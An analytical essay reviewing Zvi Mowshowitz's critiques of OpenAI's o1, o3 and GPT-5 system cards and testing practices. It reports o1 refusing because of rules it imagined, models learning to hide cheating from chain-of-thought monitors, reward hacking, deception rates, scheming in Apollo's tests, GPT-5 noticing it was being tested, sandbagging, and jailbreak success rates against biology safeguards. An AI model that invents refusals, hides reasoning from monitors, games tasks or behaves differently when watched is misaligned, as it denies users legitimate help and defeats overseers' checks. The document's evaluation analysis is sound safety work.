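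He thought the worst place to apply the penalty was the chain of thought, because this teaches the model to stop writing there that it is about to cheat. He calls doing so "The Most Forbidden Technique", and he gave the big AI companies credit for avoiding it. METR made much the same argument about penalties in general, and suggested using a monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring program so that the cheat no longer raises the score.

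Some experimental evidence supports the worry. According to METR, OpenAI found that training models not to exploit a task can sometimes lead them to cheat in cleverer ways that a monitor is less likely to catch. METR wanted more experiments, so it isn't clear how often a penalty backfires. If blatant cheating stopped, METR advised testers to look more carefully for hidden cheating before deciding that the problem was solved.

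### Comparing the deception rates

Since o1-preview, OpenAI has used a second model to read chains of thought and flag deceptive answers. Its published rates seem to show deception nearly disappearing with o1, rising sharply with o3 and halving with GPT-5.

| Model | Flagged as deceptive | What OpenAI was looking for | Conversations | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.79% | Knowingly false information, or crucial omissions | About 100,000 synthetic prompts | GPT-4o, 92% accurate on a small test set |
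| o1 | 0.17% | Same as for o1-preview | Same as for o1-preview | Same as for o1-preview |
| o3 | 4.8% | Answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions | Large set representative of real use | Model not named; 81% precision, 84% recall |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 2.1% | Same as for o3 | Same as for o3 | Same as for o3 |

The middle step of that story is unsound. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI changed the definition and the kind of conversation, and reported the monitor's accuracy in different terms. The newer definition covers false claims about actions, and o3 could take many more actions because it could use tools. The o1 figure is also odd. Of the 180 responses flagged, 91 were cases in which o1 imagined a rule against helping and refused because of it, which OpenAI said it didn't consider deception as such. Only 43 contained information that o1 apparently knew it was making up. OpenAI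 also left in a sentence saying that the responses came from o1-preview. The figures of 0.17% and 4.8% therefore don't show that o3 deceived people 28 times as often, although the reports from users and Transluce make some increase likely.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is sounder, since OpenAI applied the same monitor to both on the same kind of conversation. Mowshowitz doubted the 2.1% anyway. "That's not a very accurate monitor", he wrote of its 81% precision and 84% recall. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive responses that the monitor flags. If both figures hold in real use, you multiply the flagged rate by the precision to remove false alarms, then divide by the recall to add back what the monitor missed:

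2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

On these assumptions, the monitor's two kinds of error nearly cancel. The same correction lowers the figure for o3 from 4.8% to 4.6%.

The monitor's precision depends on how common deception is in the data, and OpenAI measured it on an internal set of examples whose mix it didn't give. Suppose 5% of those examples were deceptive. In a set of 10,000, a monitor with 84% recall would catch 420 of the 500 deceptive examples, and 81% precision would imply about 99 false alarms among the 9,500 honest ones, a rate of roughly 1%. In 10,000 GPT-5 responses, the monitor flags 210. At the same false-alarm rate, about 102 of those flags would be false and 108 correct, which implies about 128 deceptive responses in total. The true deception rate would then be 1.3%, and the monitor's precision on GPT-5 responses would be only 51%, because there would be about as many false alarms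 as before but far fewer deceptive responses to catch.

If the monitor's false-alarm rate and recall carry over to real use, and deception is rarer there than in OpenAI's examples, the correction puts GPT-5's deception rate below 2.1%. On the same assumptions, o3's true rate would be about 4.5%, and the improvement would be larger than OpenAI reported. But recall could be lower in real use. The monitor can only catch deception that shows up in the reasoning or the answer, so it would miss more if GPT-5's deceptions were subtler than the ones OpenAI tested the monitor on. At half the recall, with precision unchanged, GPT-5's true rate would be about 4%. Mowshowitz's argument about concealment gives a reason to worry about missed deceptions, which precision does not measure.

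He also objected to how OpenAI had reduced the rate. It had given GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without network access, searching with a broken tool, or answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. Then it tested for deception in very similar situations. "Aren't you kind of training on the test here?" he asked. He suspected that the model had learned to be honest in those situations and would deceive people in others.

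The results partly support him. OpenAI found that when the image was missing, deceptive responses fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5-Thinking. With broken browsing tools the rate fell from 61% to 11%, and on impossible coding tasks from 47% to 17%. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether a model declines to answer questions that have no proper answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for o3. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also mentions many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which an AI review of its reasoning had detected.

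Still, some of the improvement carried over. The flagged rate in ordinary conversation more than halved, and Apollo, which designs its scenarios to draw out deception, found deceptive actions in about 4% of GPT-5-Thinking's runs, compared with 8% of o3's. GPT-5 sometimes remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo found weak evidence that this affected the result. A version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful acted deceptively in 28% of runs. Mowshowitz highlighted this figure because, under current methods, a model passes through a helpful-only stage before it learns to be honest, and he thought that stage might be dangerous. The figure also suggests that OpenAI's later training greatly reduces deception, at least in Apollo's scenarios.

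## OpenAI's testing and release conduct

Mowshowitz thinks that testers should test the model the public will get, at full strength, and that their results should set an upper bound on what it can do. OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that its tests of dangerous capabilities gave only a lower bound, because better prompts, better software or further training might bring out more. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that you need an upper bound to decide whether a model is safe.

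No test can fully establish an upper limit on a model's dangerous abilities. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a prompt nobody tried. Developers can get closer to finding the limit by giving testers advantages that users won't have, such as a version that never refuses or permission to train the model further. A more achievable standard is that testers should have at least as good a chance of finding a dangerous ability as the public will. Most of Mowshowitz's complaints about OpenAI's testing are that testers had a worse chance than the public.

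### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

Among the results that puzzled Mowshowitz in the o1 card was that o1 solved 13% of college-level hacking contest problems within 12 attempts, while o1-preview solved 25%. When the analyst Dylan Patel asked why o1 did worse on so many tests, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon replied that OpenAI had run some of them on an earlier checkpoint, which didn't follow instructions as well. Roon wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this better. He said that OpenAI had to write more of these cards because progress was so rapid, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

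That distinction makes the problem worse, because an outdated score in a safety certificate may understate the danger, whereas one in an advertisement just undersells the product.

On the morning of 11 December, Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft of his post and asked which results applied to o1 and o1 pro. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December. He then published the post, writing that apart from the outside testers' reports there was no proper o1 system card "at all".

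This was an overstatement. In the original card, OpenAI had described the model used in its preparedness tests as "near-final" and the one METR tested as an earlier checkpoint, though both remarks were easy to miss. On 19 December OpenAI added a section explaining which version each set of tests had used. It had tested refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias on the released o1, and only the preparedness tests and the outside testing had used the near-final checkpoint. Mowshowitz was right about the tests of dangerous capabilities but wrong about the everyday safety tests. He was also wrong to assume that METR had tested the final model.

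The added section also shows that the hallucination scores came from the released o1, not the weaker checkpoint, so they count against Tyler Cowen's impression that o1 hallucinated much less.

OpenAI argued that its earlier capability results still applied to the released o1, because the later changes used the same base model and only slightly improved how it followed formats and instructions. But OpenAI had blamed o1's poor hacking scores largely on o1-preview being better at following instructions. If that was the reason, the released model would probably have scored higher than the version tested for the system card.

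Mowshowitz had hoped that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes got to test the released version of o1, but they tested an early version that lacked some safeguards and had faults in how it called tools and formatted its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes adapted their software to help it recover from errors. US AISI then found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges within ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 35%. This gives some support to Mowshowitz's suspicion that OpenAI's setup had held o1 back. UK AISI's results don't support it, because on its own challenges o1 only tied with the best comparison model at "apprentice" level and did worse at the easier, non-expert level.

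Better testing probably wouldn't have stopped the release. OpenAI could deploy a model rated medium, and Mowshowitz said he would be surprised if o1 turned out to deserve a high rating. He worried that the same mistakes could hide a high rating in a later model. OpenAI also launched an improved version of o1 on 17 December, two days before it clarified the card, and wrote that the card didn't cover this version. OpenAI's list of tested checkpoints didn't include o1 pro either.

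### METR's two hours and his guess of four

Mowshowitz thought METR's evaluation was the most important part of o1's system card. With METR's basic software, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the software, for instance by having o1 choose among six options at each step, the model did about as well as people given two hours per task.

METR thought even this was too low to serve as an upper bound. It judged about 70% of the remaining failures probably spurious, caused by problems such as misusing the tools rather than a real lack of ability. OpenAI hadn't told METR which tool formats it had trained o1 to use. Mowshowitz expected such faults to be "super easy to fix". He noted that a little tuning had already taken o1 from one hour to two, and wrote that o1, especially o1 pro, might soon reach "plausibly even 4+ hours".

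He was probably too optimistic about the repairs. METR uses "spurious" broadly, and one of its researchers estimated from earlier models that a little work fixes about half of such failures. If an agent failed 60 tasks out of 100, about 42 of the failures would be spurious and 21 of those easy to fix, so fixing them would raise its successes from 40 to at most 61. That would be a large gain, but whether it amounts to two more hours depends on how much better people do with four hours than with two.

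METR's later results don't support the guess. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts o3's time horizon at around 110 minutes, somewhat above the hour and a half METR reported elsewhere. METR found o3 more capable than the other public models it had tested, so o1's time horizon should be shorter than o3's and far below four hours.

These figures don't strictly refute him, because the two measures differ. METR's o1 result compared the model's average score on a set of tasks with the average of people who had two hours for each. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. People with a two-hour limit will finish many short tasks and few very long ones, and a model can reach the same average with a different mix of successes. Matching their average therefore doesn't imply a two-hour time horizon. METR later mentioned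 that three engineer-weeks had more than doubled o1's score on a forerunner of the time horizon. Mowshowitz cited this in his o3 review, but it is probably the same improvement he had already counted.

### o3: a new framework and a missing card

In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for publishing o3's system card on time, when Google still hadn't published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also liked how much data it contained and that METR and Apollo had taken part in the testing. He thought the people involved cared and were doing much better than many others, but that their efforts were still inadequate.

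OpenAI had replaced its Preparedness Framework two days before releasing o3, which made Mowshowitz nervous. He wondered whether OpenAI had changed the rules because the old ones would have blocked o3. He believed the answer was no, "but I notice that if it was yes, I wouldn't know". The new framework no longer tracked persuasion, for example, one of the two areas in which o1 had rated medium. That rating hadn't blocked o1, so there is no sign that dropping the category let o3 through. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by rating o3 under both versions.

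Mowshowitz's complaint about testing time has more evidence. METR had three weeks to test o3, used only simple software, and wrote that it had made no effort to draw out the model's full abilities. It couldn't read o3's chain of thought, and OpenAI gave it limited information about the model. METR added that its setup wouldn't have caught a model that was deliberately underperforming, though it didn't think this especially likely. Mowshowitz reasoned that if three engineer-weeks of work could double o1's score, the same work on o3 would have produced very different results.

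Mowshowitz also asked for a separate system card for o3-pro, which OpenAI planned to release within weeks, or "a damn good explanation for why not". The o3 model was already close to some of the thresholds. OpenAI released o3-pro without its own card. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, it should say so. Mowshowitz still wanted o3-pro's results on the charts.

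He had a good case, because the extra computation in a pro version can raise a model's score, as o1's mathematics results had shown. OpenAI therefore needed to measure the effect before treating it as negligible.

### GPT-5: better access and some gaps

METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, as it had with o3, but it got much more help from OpenAI. It could read the model's chain of thought in some tests, and OpenAI answered all its key questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning. Mowshowitz quoted METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, as saying that OpenAI deserved "a bunch of credit" for sharing sensitive information. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate outside human control. According to OpenAI, the information it shared made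 METR much more confident than in earlier pre-release tests. Some of that confidence still depends on OpenAI's statements being true. Since METR had no more time than with o3, access seems to have mattered at least as much as time.

Mowshowitz was also fairly positive about the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse help with weapons and added two automatic checks. The first flags anything related to biology and passes it to a second model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. Users who keep asking for dangerous material risk a ban. In a test run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers got past the model itself in 277 of 28,367 attempts, or just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that the automatic checks would have blocked 58, and considered the other two grading errors.

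If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Mowshowitz noticed this and thought the 1% rate was low enough only if each failed attempt risked getting the user caught and new accounts were hard to create. In Gray Swan's test, the system blocked attackers every four messages on average. UK AISI found one technique that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was fixing the vulnerability and that the attempts needed to find it would have led to a ban.

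Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI centring the system card on GPT-5's thinking model when customers could buy the stronger Pro setting. He wanted OpenAI to use Pro at least for every preparedness test without a time limit. OpenAI did this for its biological tests, because the extra computation can raise scores and the model was already near the "High" threshold. It didn't repeat its general safety tests on Pro, arguing that the thinking model's results were strong proxies. This is at least the kind of explanation he had wanted for o3-pro.

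The explanation is less convincing for cybersecurity. GPT-5's thinking model solved none of the simulated network attacks without help, while the smaller thinking-mini solved one of them twice in 30 tries. Mowshowitz found OpenAI "remarkably uncurious" about this. In the current version of the card, OpenAI suggests that the larger model typically wrote shorter solutions. If that's the reason, more computation might have helped the larger model too. OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts worked, which gives some of the benefit of running attempts in parallel. It also ran its preparedness tests at a higher verbosity setting than customers could choose, and this setting gave its testers an advantage over the public.

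Days before GPT-5, OpenAI released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. It had tested the model by training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company hadn't done the same with the much stronger GPT-5. Mowshowitz understood why, since outsiders can't retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. He still wanted the test, and asked OpenAI to run it before letting customers fine-tune GPT-5.

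Adler suggested that skipping the test might be one reason OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 was "High". But OpenAI had already adopted the safeguards for that rating, so skipping the test probably affected what people knew about GPT-5 more than how well OpenAI protected it. OpenAI had also tested a version trained never to refuse, which the biosecurity group SecureBio found about as capable as the equivalent version of o3.

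Mowshowitz's last complaint was that OpenAI might have stronger models that nobody outside the company had tested. Altman had said that OpenAI "can release much, much smarter models", and Mowshowitz argued that any such models would be the most dangerous and most in need of testing. Altman's remark doesn't show that OpenAI had finished such a model or was using one, but METR's evaluation of GPT-5 supports the general point that unreleased models need testing. Before its release, a model can speed up AI research inside the company, or someone can steal it. METR noted that if it had found serious risks of this kind in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access.

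### When the model knows it is being tested

METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified METR and the specific task, though in others it named the wrong organisation. Apollo found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 10–20% of Apollo's tests, and less often in runs where it went on to deceive. GPT-5 may therefore behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

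This makes Apollo's deception rate of about 4% harder to interpret, but the test awareness that GPT-5 expressed in its chain of thought can't change the rate much. Suppose the model recognised the test in 20% of runs and never deceived in those. Its deception rate in the other runs would then be 5%. Even that correction is probably too large, because Apollo found that GPT-5 often schemed after considering that it might be in a test. The error could be larger if the model recognises tests without writing so in its chain of thought.

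A model might do badly on a capability test on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. METR searched 789 runs with an AI monitor and found no clear evidence of it. By Mowshowitz's account, METR wouldn't start to worry until a model could complete 40-hour tasks half the time, and 40 hours is about 17 times GPT-5's measured time horizon. METR thought that consistently hiding a gap that large would be far beyond current models.

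The search depends on reading the model's reasoning, and METR found that some of it wasn't easy to interpret. In April 2026 OpenAI added further tests to the card, which showed that monitors do substantially better when they can read GPT-5's chain of thought than when they see only its actions, and that the model is poor at controlling its chain of thought when users ask it to. Both results make METR's conclusion more credible. Mowshowitz accepted that GPT-5 wasn't skilled enough to sandbag and probably had no reason to, but he thought sandbagging would become inevitable once a model was skilled enough and stood to gain from it.

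### The GPT-5 launch, and reporting since

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had also botched the launch of GPT-5. Users who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the router had picked the wrong model, and he suspected that OpenAI had an incentive to send questions to the cheaper one. The choice of model could also affect safety. The thinking model did very well on OpenAI's self-harm tests, and he suggested sending it every conversation about self-harm. Users also complained that they had lost access to older models and faced severe usage limits. OpenAI had dealt with these complaints by the time he published his first GPT-5 review.

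The night before the release, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. He later tried to explain that OpenAI was on the rebels' side. Mowshowitz joked that the company had built a Death Star, including its exposed vents, then asked everyone involved to stop the cryptic posts and take the subject seriously. He didn't think anyone meant harm.

OpenAI's reporting has improved in one respect since o1. The GPT-5 card specifies, alongside the result, that the deception monitoring used a "near-final version". But OpenAI also revises cards after publication, which can make them harder to check. Mowshowitz quoted the GPT-5 card as reporting more than 9,000 hours of outside testing by over 400 people, and thought 22.5 hours each was too little. The current version reports more than 5,000 hours, or about 12.5 each, and the passage doesn't explain the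 change.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes some of this reporting mandatory. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. As enacted, the law also requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. These developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about unreported models, although the public doesn't see those summaries. The law doesn't specifically require a developer to say which checkpoint produced each result.
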